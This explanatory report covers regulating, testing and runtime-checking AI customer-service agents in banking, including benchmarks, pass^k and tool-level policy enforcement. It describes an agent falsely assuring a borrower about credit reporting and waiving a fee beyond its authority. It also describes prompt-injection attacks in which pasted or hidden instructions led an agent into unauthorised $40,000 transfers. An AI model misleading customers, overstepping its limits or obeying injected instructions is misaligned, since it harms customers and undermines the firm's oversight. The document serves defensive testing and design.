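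The company that uses a high-risk system, its *deployer*, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, and monitor how the system operates. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Before first using a system for credit scoring or for life or health insurance, the deployer must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

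These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems in any risk class have had to ensure that people can tell they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. A bank that has an agent built and runs it under its own name normally counts as a provider, so it can't leave disclosure to its vendor. Its testers need to check that the notice appears in every channel, including the phone.

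EU Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, lets a consumer who is buying a financial service at a distance insist on human help if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right continues after the sale in justified cases. A policy like the one in τ-Knowledge, where some customers have to ask four times before the agent may transfer them, would be hard to reconcile with this right.

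### Health and insurance

Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the label must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, and messages about administrative matters such as billing and appointments. A conversation can easily move from administrative to clinical matters. A patient rescheduling an operation might ask whether to stop taking her blood thinner first, and the clinic needs to know that the label appears when the agent answers.

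The usual reference for US insurers is a model bulletin adopted by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in December 2023. Roughly half the states have since issued it in some form, and they expect insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems that covers governance, testing for errors, bias and drift, and checks on vendors. The bulletin is guidance, but the law behind it, each state's ban on unfair trade and claims practices, is binding. An agent that misstates what a policy covers can therefore put the insurer in breach even if the written programme is excellent.

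### When a vendor supplies the agent

A firm that buys its agent from a vendor keeps all these duties. The FCA's October examples confirm that firms are responsible for AI services from third parties, and O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports the regulator's concern that firms rely too heavily on those providers. The US banking agencies, in June 2023 guidance, and FINRA, in a 2021 notice on outsourcing, also said that firms remain responsible when they use vendors.

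Mills points out that firms remain accountable even when they do not directly control a model's behaviour or changes to it. To meet its duties, a bank needs a contract that gives it advance notice of changes, time to test the new version, access to the traces, and prompt notice of faults found by other customers. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get all of this from a large AI company, but it can at least run the same test conversations every day to detect unannounced changes.

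In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Regulators then oversee that supplier directly, but firms keep their own responsibilities. Firms must also decide how long an important service could be down before customers suffered intolerable harm, and test whether they can stay within that limit. A bank whose agent handles most conversations must therefore plan for a day when the model is unavailable and customers all call the remaining staff.

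### The late-fee conversation under these rules

The borrower's agent made four mistakes, and the law treats them very differently depending on where she lives.

| The agent's mistake | US bank | UK bank | Bank in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised that nothing would reach the credit bureau | Probably deceptive under the Dodd-Frank Act | Breach of FCA rules on misleading communications | Probably a misleading practice under national consumer law |
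| Made no offer of hardship help | No general federal duty for a personal loan, but breaks the bank's policy | Probable breach: FCA rules require forbearance towards customers in arrears | For loans made after 20 November 2026, lenders need policies on reasonable forbearance |
| Logged no complaint | No general federal duty for a personal loan, but breaks the bank's policy | Breach of FCA complaints rules | Falls short of guidelines from EU supervisors |
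| Waived a second fee | Breaks only the bank's policy | Breaks only the bank's policy | Breaks only the bank's policy |

The false promise is the only one of the four likely to break the law everywhere. It is material because the borrower may rely on it and skip her next payment. At the rate assumed earlier, 400 borrowers hear it each month, and a regulator would be more interested in the other 399 than in this borrower.

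The complaint matters most in the UK, where a complaint is broadly any expression of dissatisfaction, justified or not, that alleges loss, distress or inconvenience. The agent may have resolved it on the spot by waiving the fee, but the bank would still have to record it and send the borrower a short written notice that she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service if she is unhappy with the result. If the agent failed to recognise the complaint, the bank would miss both steps.

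The second waiver breaks only the bank's own policy, but the agent still exceeded its authority, and a supervisor would want to know what else it can do beyond its limits. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, so the bank could face a serious legal problem if the agent granted these $35 waivers more often to some groups than to others.

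A bank can't prevent every such mistake, and most of these regimes don't require it to. It should be able to show that it tested how the agent handles a borrower who asks for a second waiver, measured how often the agent offered hardship help, and gave a named manager the power to switch the agent off.

### Should regulators write rules for AI?

The FCA has consistently declined to introduce new rules for AI. In the statement of its approach, it says it plans no extra regulations and relies on existing frameworks that focus on outcomes. One of its department heads repeated in October 2026 that it would not push for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* describes UK regulators as having resisted calls for an AI rulebook.

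Their best argument is that the technology moves faster than rule-makers do. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. FINRA's approval rule shows how a precise requirement can become hard to apply. It made sense for brochures, but now raises the question of whether a paragraph's legal category changes when a 26th customer reads it. The EU's experience also supports the argument, since legislators postponed the high-risk duties less than a week before they were due to apply.

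Critics reply that under a duty to produce good outcomes, a firm learns what it should have done only after something has gone wrong. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee was not confident that the UK's financial system was ready for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. The committee wanted comprehensive, practical guidance from the FCA by the end of the year. LawFuel reports that firms welcomed the FCA's promise of no AI-specific rules but struggled to work out how existing rules apply to new uses. A large bank can hire lawyers to resolve that uncertainty, while a small lender may guess or not use AI at all.

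The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the committee recommended guidance, which the FCA has begun to supply, and the firms that prefer outcome-based rules also want to know what regulators expect. Firms have an interest in avoiding new law, so their support for the present system is weak evidence that it protects customers. But AI-specific law would not necessarily specify what checks firms must make either. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but it does not state how many conversations to check or how accurate the checks must be, and it imposes no such duty on firms that deploy an ordinary late-fee agent.

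None of these texts contains a numerical requirement. Regulators could set one without mentioning any technology, for example by requiring firms to measure how often their agents break each serious rule and to report the margin of error. Such a requirement would be specific, concern outcomes, and still apply after a change of model. CMS's 90% standards for Medicare's call centres worked in a similar way. The figure would have to depend on the rule, though, because a bank's agent that met a 90% standard for truthful statements about credit records could still mislead 2,000 of 20,000 borrowers every month.

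## How can an agent be tested before it meets customers?

A bank can test an AI agent as it might test a new employee, by having someone pretend to be a customer. A second language model can play this role, as a *simulated customer*. The bank can then run thousands of practice conversations overnight on a copy of its systems, where a wrong refund costs nothing. It is harder to decide what the simulated customers should ask for and what counts as a correct response.

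### From policy to test cases

Compliance teams write operating policies for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. For example, "Offer hardship help to anyone in financial difficulty" leaves unclear whether losing a job is enough or whether the customer must also have missed a payment. Before testing, the bank has to resolve these ambiguities and restate each rule as a condition, an action the agent must or must not take, and the evidence that would show whether it complied. For the rule allowing one waiver a year, the condition is a waiver within the past 12 months, the forbidden action is another waiver, and the evidence is the account's fee history. The bank has to decide on the 12-month period because "one a year" could also mean one per calendar year.

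For longer procedures, a firm can build tests from a flow chart. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, did this with three flow charts, including one for loan applications. Each box in a chart is a task, such as checking identity, and specifies the tools for that task and the conditions for moving to the next box. Software lists every route through the chart, and each route becomes a test. The researchers added two variants, one in which the customer leaves out a required detail and one in which a tool fails. In both, the agent should stop.

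These variants exposed far more failures than the plain routes. With the whole procedure in its instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.87 out of 1 when nothing went wrong, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when the customer left something out. When the software gave the model one step at a time, the last two scores rose to 0.86 and 0.53. The scoring is harsh because a single missing, extra or misplaced tool call earns zero. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design in its own product, and GPT-4o is long out of date. Still, a bank that tested only cooperative customers and working tools would have seen the 0.87 score and missed the drop in the other two cases.

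Balaji's team had a language model draft ten flow charts and asked five contact-centre workers to check each one. Only four of the ten got approval from all five workers, so a bank probably shouldn't let a model turn its policy into tests without human supervision.

A few simple conditions can be combined into many test cases. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines 15 groups of small phone faults into 2,285 tasks. A bank testing how an agent handles late fees could similarly combine five waiver histories (none, seven months ago, 364 days ago, exactly a year ago, two years ago) with four signs of hardship, from an open statement to none. Adding three ways of complaining and a choice of whether to ask about credit records would bring the total to 120 scenarios. The dates near the one-year boundary are worth extra runs, because Huyut's simulated bank showed that agents can be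 very bad at counting days.

Barres and colleagues also used software to confirm that each task was unsolved at the start and solved after the right steps. Without that check, a test suite can contain tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, or that no agent could pass.

The suite should also include simulated customers who are dishonest. One might claim that a supervisor has already approved the waiver, or paste in text that imitates an instruction from the bank. Another might ask for a password reset to be sent to an email address that isn't on file, which is roughly how hackers took over Instagram accounts. Any fault that reaches a real customer should become a test scenario, so that the bank notices if it comes back.

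For ordinary requests, the best source of tests is the firm's own past conversations with customers. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, started from about 350,000 real transcripts held by Dialpad, a business phone company. A language model extracted the steps human staff had taken, and software grouped them into 858 workflows. After automated and expert checks, 80 remained. From these the team produced 1,800 candidate scenarios and kept 500, all of which GPT-5.5 could complete. Requiring that is a sensible way to remove broken tests, but it also removes hard ones, so a bank that copied it might throw out the cases its agent is most likely to get wrong.

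### Marking the conversation

Most of these test suites descend from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which was built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each simulated customer has instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, a shopper described as "in debt and sad today, but very brief" wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts.

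The conversation can go in any direction, but the instructions allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, code compares the shop's database with the correct one and looks for the two amounts in the agent's messages. This takes almost no time and requires no judgement about wording. To make sure each task had only one correct outcome, the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times and investigated those with low success rates.

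An agent can still reach the right outcome in the wrong way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that returned the bottle without asking the shopper to confirm would pass, although the shop's policy requires confirmation. A bank therefore also needs code that checks the trace, for example to verify that the identity check came before the account look-up. To check wording, it needs an *LLM judge*, a language model that marks conversations against a scorecard or the operating policy. The false promise about the credit bureau changes no database record, so only a review of the conversation could catch it.

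Code checks and LLM judges can produce very different results. In the Dialpad tests, GPT-5.4 passed the code checks in 90.6% of scenarios. These checked only that the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool and ended the conversation. Five LLM judges also assessed whether the agent had followed the workflow and reported its actions accurately, and they passed 45.0% of scenarios on average. The judges' individual pass rates ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%, and no human marked the same conversations, so we don't know which judge was most accurate.

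### Passing every time

A model can answer differently each time, so one successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent handles a scenario correctly 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

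To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each scenario n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that scenario is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k runs, and the top counts the groups that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%.

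The proper estimate, 20% here, is right on average but very rough for any one scenario. It would have been 100% if the tenth run had also succeeded, so it is useful only as an average over many scenarios. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power instead gives too high an answer across many scenarios, because lucky results raise the average more than unlucky ones lower it.

Comparing pass^8 with the ordinary success rate shows whether failures are spread across scenarios or concentrated in a few. If an agent fails one attempt in ten in every scenario, its success rate is 90% and its pass^8 is 43%. If it always handles nine scenarios in ten and always fails the remaining one, both figures are 90%. Concentrated failures are easier to deal with, because engineers know where to look and the bank can send those cases to staff in the meantime.

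GPT-4o's failures in 2024 were fairly concentrated in certain tasks. It completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2%.

The ordinary success rate is still a better guide than pass^k to how many customers an agent would fail to help. Pass^k measures how consistently the agent treats customers with the same problem.

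### Harder tests

In many service conversations, the customer has to do something too, such as approve a payment in an app or upload a payslip. Barres and colleagues gave their simulated customers a mock phone that the agent could not operate, so the agent had to talk them through fixing it. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher. Models have since improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the phone tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

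Banking has proved harder. The fictional bank in *τ-Knowledge* has 698 documents, and the average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten tool calls. The agent can discover some of its tools only by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent must cancel it instead because of the card's policy and recent transactions.

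In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of the 97 banking tasks on a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. Searching for documents was only part of the problem, because the best score was still 39.7% when agents were given the documents they needed. By December 2026 Qwen3.8 Max had the top score at 51.3%, double the March figure, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

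Most people who write to a bank have simpler problems than the ones in these tests, so a 51% score doesn't mean that half of a bank's customers would get the wrong result. A careful bank would start its agent on those simpler problems. But these are the closest public tests of whether an agent can handle disputes and open accounts without staff, and the best models still fail about half the tasks.

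Complaints pose a different difficulty because customers may reveal the facts only gradually. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,500 scenarios based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery and ride-hailing companies. None involves a financial firm. The simulated customer knows the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds. Qwen3-32B offered compensation in the opening turn of 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro waited longer but had still made an offer by the second turn in 79% of conversations.

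The agent in the late-fee conversation did much the same when it waived the fee without asking about the lost job. Tests with patient customers may miss this, since Ng and colleagues found that very aggressive customers could push agents into giving in too easily. With passive customers, agents tended to wait for information instead of asking for it. A bank should test its agent with both aggressive and passive customers.

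### Phone agents

A bank with a good set of text tests can convert them to speech. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic voices and background noise, keeping the original correct answers. They compared three models' results in text and speech on 313 requests that each needed a tool. Scores fell by only 1.8 to 4.8 points in speech. The most common new error was to choose the right tool but give it a wrong or incomplete value. In a bank, that might mean the wrong amount or account number.

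Vague wording lowered scores far more than switching from text to speech did. When the same researchers rewrote the requests to be ambiguous, one model's score on text alone fell from 62.2% to 37.6%. A bank whose phone agent performs badly should therefore test it on vague written requests before paying for better speech recognition. The tests used synthetic speech, which is easier to understand than a real caller, so the small gap between text and speech would probably be larger with real customers.

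The gap between text and voice was much larger in whole phone conversations. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise and varied accents. Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the conversations, since one misheard name can make the rest of the task fail. The comparison was also less even, because the text model reasons before it answers.

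Voice agents are improving quickly. In May 2026 Barres, who worked on both Sierra's phone-repair and voice tests, reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that don't reason before answering. But in August, no system tested in *DuplexWorld* (2026) completed more than 67.4% of tasks in any of its six simulated settings, so a bank can't assume an agent that passed in chat is ready for the phone.

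### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

All these tests assume that a model playing a customer behaves enough like a real customer. People who have read these simulated conversations mostly find them believable. Ng and colleagues asked raters with at least two years' experience in service work to judge 200 of them. The average realism score was 4.12 out of 5, and 85.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

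A simulated customer can be believable without being typical. If every simulated borrower writes in full sentences and answers each question, a rater might find each one realistic, but the bank would learn nothing about the borrower who types "why 35??" and leaves after two replies.

Simulated customers also make plain mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample for errors by the simulated customer, such as contradicting its own instructions. They found errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone-repair conversations. In 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the error caused the agent to fail by making the task impossible. The phone-repair customers made fewer errors largely because they had a mock phone and could report what it showed. A bank could similarly give its simulated borrowers a mock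 banking app instead of a written life story.

The personality chosen for a test customer also affects the results. The phone-repair customers included a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones and a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and gives information only when asked. Agents generally did better with the administrator. A bank that tested its agent only with customers like the administrator could release one that fails the people the UK's Consumer Duty is most meant to protect.

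Test results also depend on which model plays the customer. Ng and colleagues tested seven agents with GPT-5 as the customer and again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The top two agents remained the top two, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.23 out of 5 with one customer and 2.73 with the other, which moved it from third place to fifth. The researchers call the results broadly consistent. That is fair for the top two, but a bank choosing between two mid-ranked models could easily pick the wrong one.

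Comparisons with live traffic would be better evidence. Balaji and colleagues marked their simulated conversations with the same automated scorecard their company uses for clients' real ones. The simulated conversations scored 84.4%, which they describe as comparable to production. This is mildly reassuring, but the scorecard mainly covers things like empathy, clarity and whether the agent resolved the request, so two sets of conversations can have the same average score and contain quite different violations.

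Once a bank has some live conversations, it can compare how often its agent follows each rule with simulated and real customers. Suppose the agent offers hardship help to 96% of simulated borrowers who need it but to only 80% of real ones. The simulated borrowers probably state their troubles more clearly. The bank can then rewrite those scenarios using real borrowers' words and test again.

### Why a public score isn't enough

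An agent's score on a public benchmark is helpful for narrowing down a list of models, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will follow one bank's rules. A vendor may still offer the score as evidence that its agent is safe to use.

When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%. The shop's rules were close to common sense, so the model could mostly guess them. On the airline tasks, which had arbitrary baggage allowances, its score fell from 33% to 11%. A bank's limit of one waiver a year is more like a baggage allowance, so a high score on the shop tasks would be poor evidence that an agent can follow that limit.

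Rankings also change from one test to another. In the speech tests by Laskar and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live was the best of seven models at making the correct tool call but fourth at deciding whether a request needed a tool. A score also reflects the software the model runs in, and Huyut's experiment suggests that this software can make a large difference.

Public tests are also weak because anyone can read the questions. In December 2025, the Princeton-hosted leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because the worked examples given to the agent included tasks from the test. Some tasks also have wrong answers. Sierra included corrections to its older tests when it released a new version in March 2026.

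### Pass marks and a gradual release

As with QA scores, a single average would hide serious violations, so the bank should set a pass mark for each rule based on the harm that breaking it would do. The marks for the late-fee agent might look like this.

| Rule | How the test checks it | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before account details | Code reads the order of steps in the trace | No failures in 1,000 runs |
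| No false statements about credit records | LLM judge, with a human confirming doubtful cases | No failures in 1,000 runs |
| Complaints logged | Code checks the complaints register | 99% |
| Hardship help offered | LLM judge reads the transcript | 98%, and at least 95% for each way of expressing hardship |
| At most one waiver a year | Code checks the fee history | 97% |
| Clear and polite wording | LLM judge | 90% |

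The waiver rule has a more lenient pass mark than the rules on identity checks and credit records because breaking it costs the bank $35 and doesn't hurt the borrower. Even the strictest pass marks leave some risk. An agent that makes no false promises in 1,000 test runs could still make them in about 0.3% of conversations, which is 60 a month if 20,000 borrowers ask about late fees each month.

The bank should choose these marks before it sees any results, when nobody is yet under pressure to meet a launch date. It should also keep some scenarios away from the engineers. If they edit the agent's instructions until all 120 scenarios pass, they may have fixed little beyond those 120 conversations. Testing the agent on scenarios the engineers haven't seen would show whether the fixes work in other conversations.

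An agent that passes is ready for a few real customers. The bank might first have it draft replies alongside its staff, without sending them, and compare the drafts with what the staff wrote. This is safe, but it can't show how customers would have reacted to the agent's replies. The bank can then give the agent a small, randomly chosen share of conversations. Random choice matters because customers who volunteer for a new chat service are probably more confident with technology than the rest.

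If the agent took 1% of the 20,000 monthly late-fee conversations, it would handle 200 a month, few enough for people to read every one. If it makes the false promise in one conversation out of fifty, the readers have a 98% chance of seeing at least one example. For a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations, the chance is only 18%, so the bank would need to keep checking for it as it raised the agent's share to 5%, then 20%.

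These are real borrowers, and some of them will get wrong answers. The bank should decide beforehand which faults would make it stop the trial, give someone the authority to stop it immediately, and correct any bad advice the same day. It can also limit the damage by having the agent start with answering questions and waiting a few weeks before allowing it to waive fees.

### Testing again after every change

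A sensible change can make an agent worse. Ng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a written procedure for handling complaints, and its average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5. When they added examples of well-handled cases to the procedure, the score fell to 3.58. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern. Most managers would expect the examples to help and would not discover the drop without a second round of tests.

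The bank therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever someone changes the model, instructions, policy, tools or knowledge base, which engineers call *regression testing*. This need not be expensive. In 2025, Barres and colleagues paid about 15 cents per conversation for the agent and the simulated customer together, so running 120 scenarios eight times each would cost about $140 at that price.

A firm may make small edits to its documents several times a day, and rerunning the full test suite each time would be excessive. For each banking task, *τ-Knowledge* lists the documents that the agent needs. A bank that kept such a list for its own test scenarios could immediately rerun those that depend on an edited document and run the full suite overnight.

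Repeated runs also help the bank tell a real change in the agent's behavior from chance variation. Ng's team ran the same 100 complaint scenarios five times without changing anything, and the average compensation Qwen3-32B offered ranged from $57.50 to $70.90. A bank that had updated its agent between two of those runs might well have attributed the difference to the update.

Suppose the late-fee agent's success rate falls from 90% to 87% after an edit. With one run of each of the 120 scenarios, chance typically produces differences of about 4 points, so the fall means little. With eight runs of each, the typical difference shrinks to 1.5 points or less, and the fall is worth investigating. The bank should again look at each rule separately. It should also avoid updating the simulated customer or the LLM judge at the same time as the agent, because it then couldn't tell which change caused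 the difference.

Changes by a vendor are harder to manage because the bank may not hear about them. Some vendors let customers choose a dated version of a model, which should stay the same until the vendor retires it. The bank can then run the old and new versions on the full test suite, compare them, and introduce the new one gradually, as it did with the original agent. It should start well before the retirement date, because if the new version fails the tests and the old one has been retired, the bank will have no agent to use.

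If the vendor supplies the whole agent, fixing the model version isn't enough, because the vendor can also change the instructions or the search software. The daily test conversations suggested earlier can still reveal such changes. Suppose the bank picks 40 scenarios that the agent normally passes 99% of the time, reruns any failure at once, and raises an alarm if the second run fails too. Chance would cause only one or two false alarms a year. An update that made the agent fail one of those scenarios every time would set off the alarm the next day, but several hundred borrowers might have talked to the new version by then.

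## What can be checked while the conversation is still going on?

A *runtime check* inspects or blocks a message or action during a conversation, so it can stop faults that testing missed before they harm a customer.

Suppose the borrower in the late-fee conversation writes, "I lost my job and you charged me $35 for being nine days late. That's unfair and I want to complain. Can you waive it?" The bank can run checks when this message arrives, when the agent tries to use a tool, and when the agent has drafted its reply.

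### When the message arrives

Software can screen the message before the agent sees it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a screen that looks for keywords first, then compares the message with triggers written in ordinary language. If several triggers fit, a language model picks one. The keyword "complain" would flag this borrower's message, but a message like "I'm really not happy about this" would need the second step. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a language model drafts the screen's instructions from the firm's own documents, and people review the draft before the firm uses it.

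The screen should block some messages, such as text that imitates an instruction from the bank. The borrower's message is legitimate, but it contains a complaint and a sign of hardship, and each should trigger a response.

Code can also respond without transferring the customer to a human. It can open a complaint record as soon as the screen detects a complaint, whatever the agent does next. An employee can close a mistaken record in a minute, while missing a complaint can break the law in the UK, so the threshold for opening one should be low. When a borrower mentions losing a job, code can add an offer of hardship help to the reply. It can add the same offer for a borrower who mentions no trouble but has missed three payments.

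Escalation should have a higher threshold. A customer who mentions suicide needs a trained person immediately, and one who asks for a human may have a right to one. But if every mention of money trouble caused a transfer, a large share of late-fee conversations would end up in a queue. Borrowers with simple questions would wait needlessly, and staff would have less time for people in real distress.

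### Putting the rule in the tool

Next, the agent tries to look up the account. The look-up tool should return nothing unless the bank's login system has recorded a successful identity check for this customer in this session. If the tool accepted the agent's own report that it had checked her identity, an impostor would only have to convince the agent.

Then the agent tries to waive the fee. Code in the waiver tool reads the fee history, finds the waiver from seven months ago, and returns an error that quotes the rule. The agent can still apologise and offer something else, but it can't waive the fee. The bank could also have the tool hold the request until a supervisor approves it. OpenAI recommends this kind of pause before actions such as cancellations and edits.

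If the one-waiver rule appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent has to remember it, find the earlier waiver, count the months correctly and refuse a sympathetic customer. A mistake at any step lets a second waiver through. A check coded into the tool gives the same answer every time, even after the vendor updates the model, and an engineer can test it on both sides of the 12-month boundary in seconds. It also counts days reliably, which the agents in Huyut's simulated bank had trouble doing.

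*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at IBM that automates much of the work of writing this code. It uses language models to match each part of an airline's policy to the tool it governs, write examples of permitted and forbidden requests, and revise the code until it passes tests based on those examples. On 22 simulated tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the agent's success rate rose from 45% without the checks to 68.5% with them. The number of tasks it handled correctly in all ten attempts rose from five to 11, compared with six when the agent was instead shown the policy again before every action.

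*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured violations directly. In airline tasks, 66.3% of the changes that a small open model made to customers' bookings and accounts broke the policy. This fell to 2.6% when the policy was compiled into rules enforced at the tools. In an online shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline baseline is high partly because the study required a fresh "yes" from the customer for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the baseline is 36.8%, and the rules still reduce it to 2.6%.

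Under these rules, the share of the airline agent's conversations that ended correctly without any violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, even though the agent made only a third as many changes. In the shop, about half of the remaining violations were of two rules that the system had never turned into code.

Automatic translation can also produce absurd rules. About 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural faults. One draft turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a block on every tool, including the authentication tools. Simple software checks caught such faults but missed a phone company rule that reversed the policy's meaning. The policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests for overdue bills.

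The researchers found this fault by replaying recorded conversations that had ended well, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A bank can do the same with its own past conversations before it switches on a new rule, and have someone review every refusal.

### Rules that depend on meaning

Code can check the waiver limit because it depends on dates in the bank's records. Many other rules depend on what somebody said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline policy depended on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. For example, an agent may book a flight only after the customer has agreed to the details. The booking request is the same whether or not the customer agreed, so code that sees only the request must either block some bookings that customers agreed to or allow some that they didn't.

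Kang and colleagues also tested the checks from Zwerdling's team without access to the conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of tasks it handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 72% to 58%, because the checks blocked too many legitimate changes. When a separate instance of the model read the conversation and the policy before each change, the share rose to 78%. With GPT-5.4, the separate instance added 12 percentage points, while asking the agent to review its own action added four. There were only 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points means little, but the separate check helped all three models tested.

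A firm can also train a model specifically for this job. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Amazon researchers Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one on examples of permitted and forbidden tool calls. Compared with putting the policy in the agent's instructions, their guard cut successful attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer legitimate requests.

For the late-fee agent, the work might divide like this.

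| Rule | What code can do | What needs a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before account details | Enforce the whole rule at the look-up tool | Nothing |
| At most one waiver a year | Enforce the whole rule at the waiver tool | Nothing |
| Complaints logged | Create the record and send the required notice | Recognise the complaint |
| Hardship help offered | Spot missed payments and insert the offer | Recognise hardship in the customer's words |
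| No false statements about credit records | Insert approved wording | Find unsupported claims in the draft |

A check on tool calls can't catch a missing hardship offer, because an agent that fails to offer help makes no tool call. The bank has to check at each turn whether the agent has skipped a step. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned each policy into a chart of required steps and had a second model track the agent's position on it after every customer message. The share of tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across airline, shop and phone-company tasks. Most of the gain came from the phone-company tasks, where the policy consists largely of ordered steps. *STAGE* (2026) describes a stricter design in which ordinary code runs the chart and gives the model one limited task at a time.

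Checks on single actions can also miss a violation that builds up over several, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulated attacks on a bank, the customer had only asked a question, but hidden instructions led the agent to send $40,000 in four payments of $10,000. The rules allowed each payment because the customer had paid its recipient before. A limit on the daily total would have stopped most of the money.

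### Checking the reply

The false promise about the credit bureau involves no tool, so the bank has to check the draft itself.

Software can do this by splitting the draft into separate claims, finding the relevant policy passage for each, and using a language model to check whether the passage supports the claim. Here the passage on credit reporting lists no exceptions, so the check should block the draft. The agent can then write a new draft using the passage.

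*Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for health-related chatbots. A judge model, preferably from a different family than the chatbot's, reviews each draft while simpler software scans it for things like calorie counts and weight targets. The customer sees the draft only if every check marks it as safe. If any check marks it as unsafe or is inconclusive, the system sends a standard refusal or escalates. A bank would need to track how often this happens, since a stock refusal to a borrower's fair question is bad service. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses one model to screen both the customer's messages and the agent's replies. That is easier to maintain, but wording that the model misses in a message may well go undetected in the reply too.

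Code, rather than the agent, should supply the wording of a few important statements. When a conversation turns to credit records, code can insert a paragraph that the compliance team has approved: "We report payments that are more than 30 days late. Waiving a fee does not change this." The same method works for the notice that the customer is talking to AI, and for the notice about the ombudsman that UK firms must send after resolving a complaint. Code creates the complaint record, so it can add the ombudsman notice when it is due.

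*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) describes an agent that uses this method when negotiating freight prices. When the agent offers a carrier something other than money, a tool gives it the exact authorised wording. Fixed text sounds stiff. An agent can also contradict it in the next sentence ("but don't worry, that won't apply to you"), so the bank should check the whole message after inserting the text.

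### The cost in time

Checking a rule written in code takes almost no time. The compiled rules from Yu's team took about three millionths of a second per decision. When the team had a language model check each change instead, the average simulated conversation took 74% longer, at 37.1 seconds rather than 21.3.

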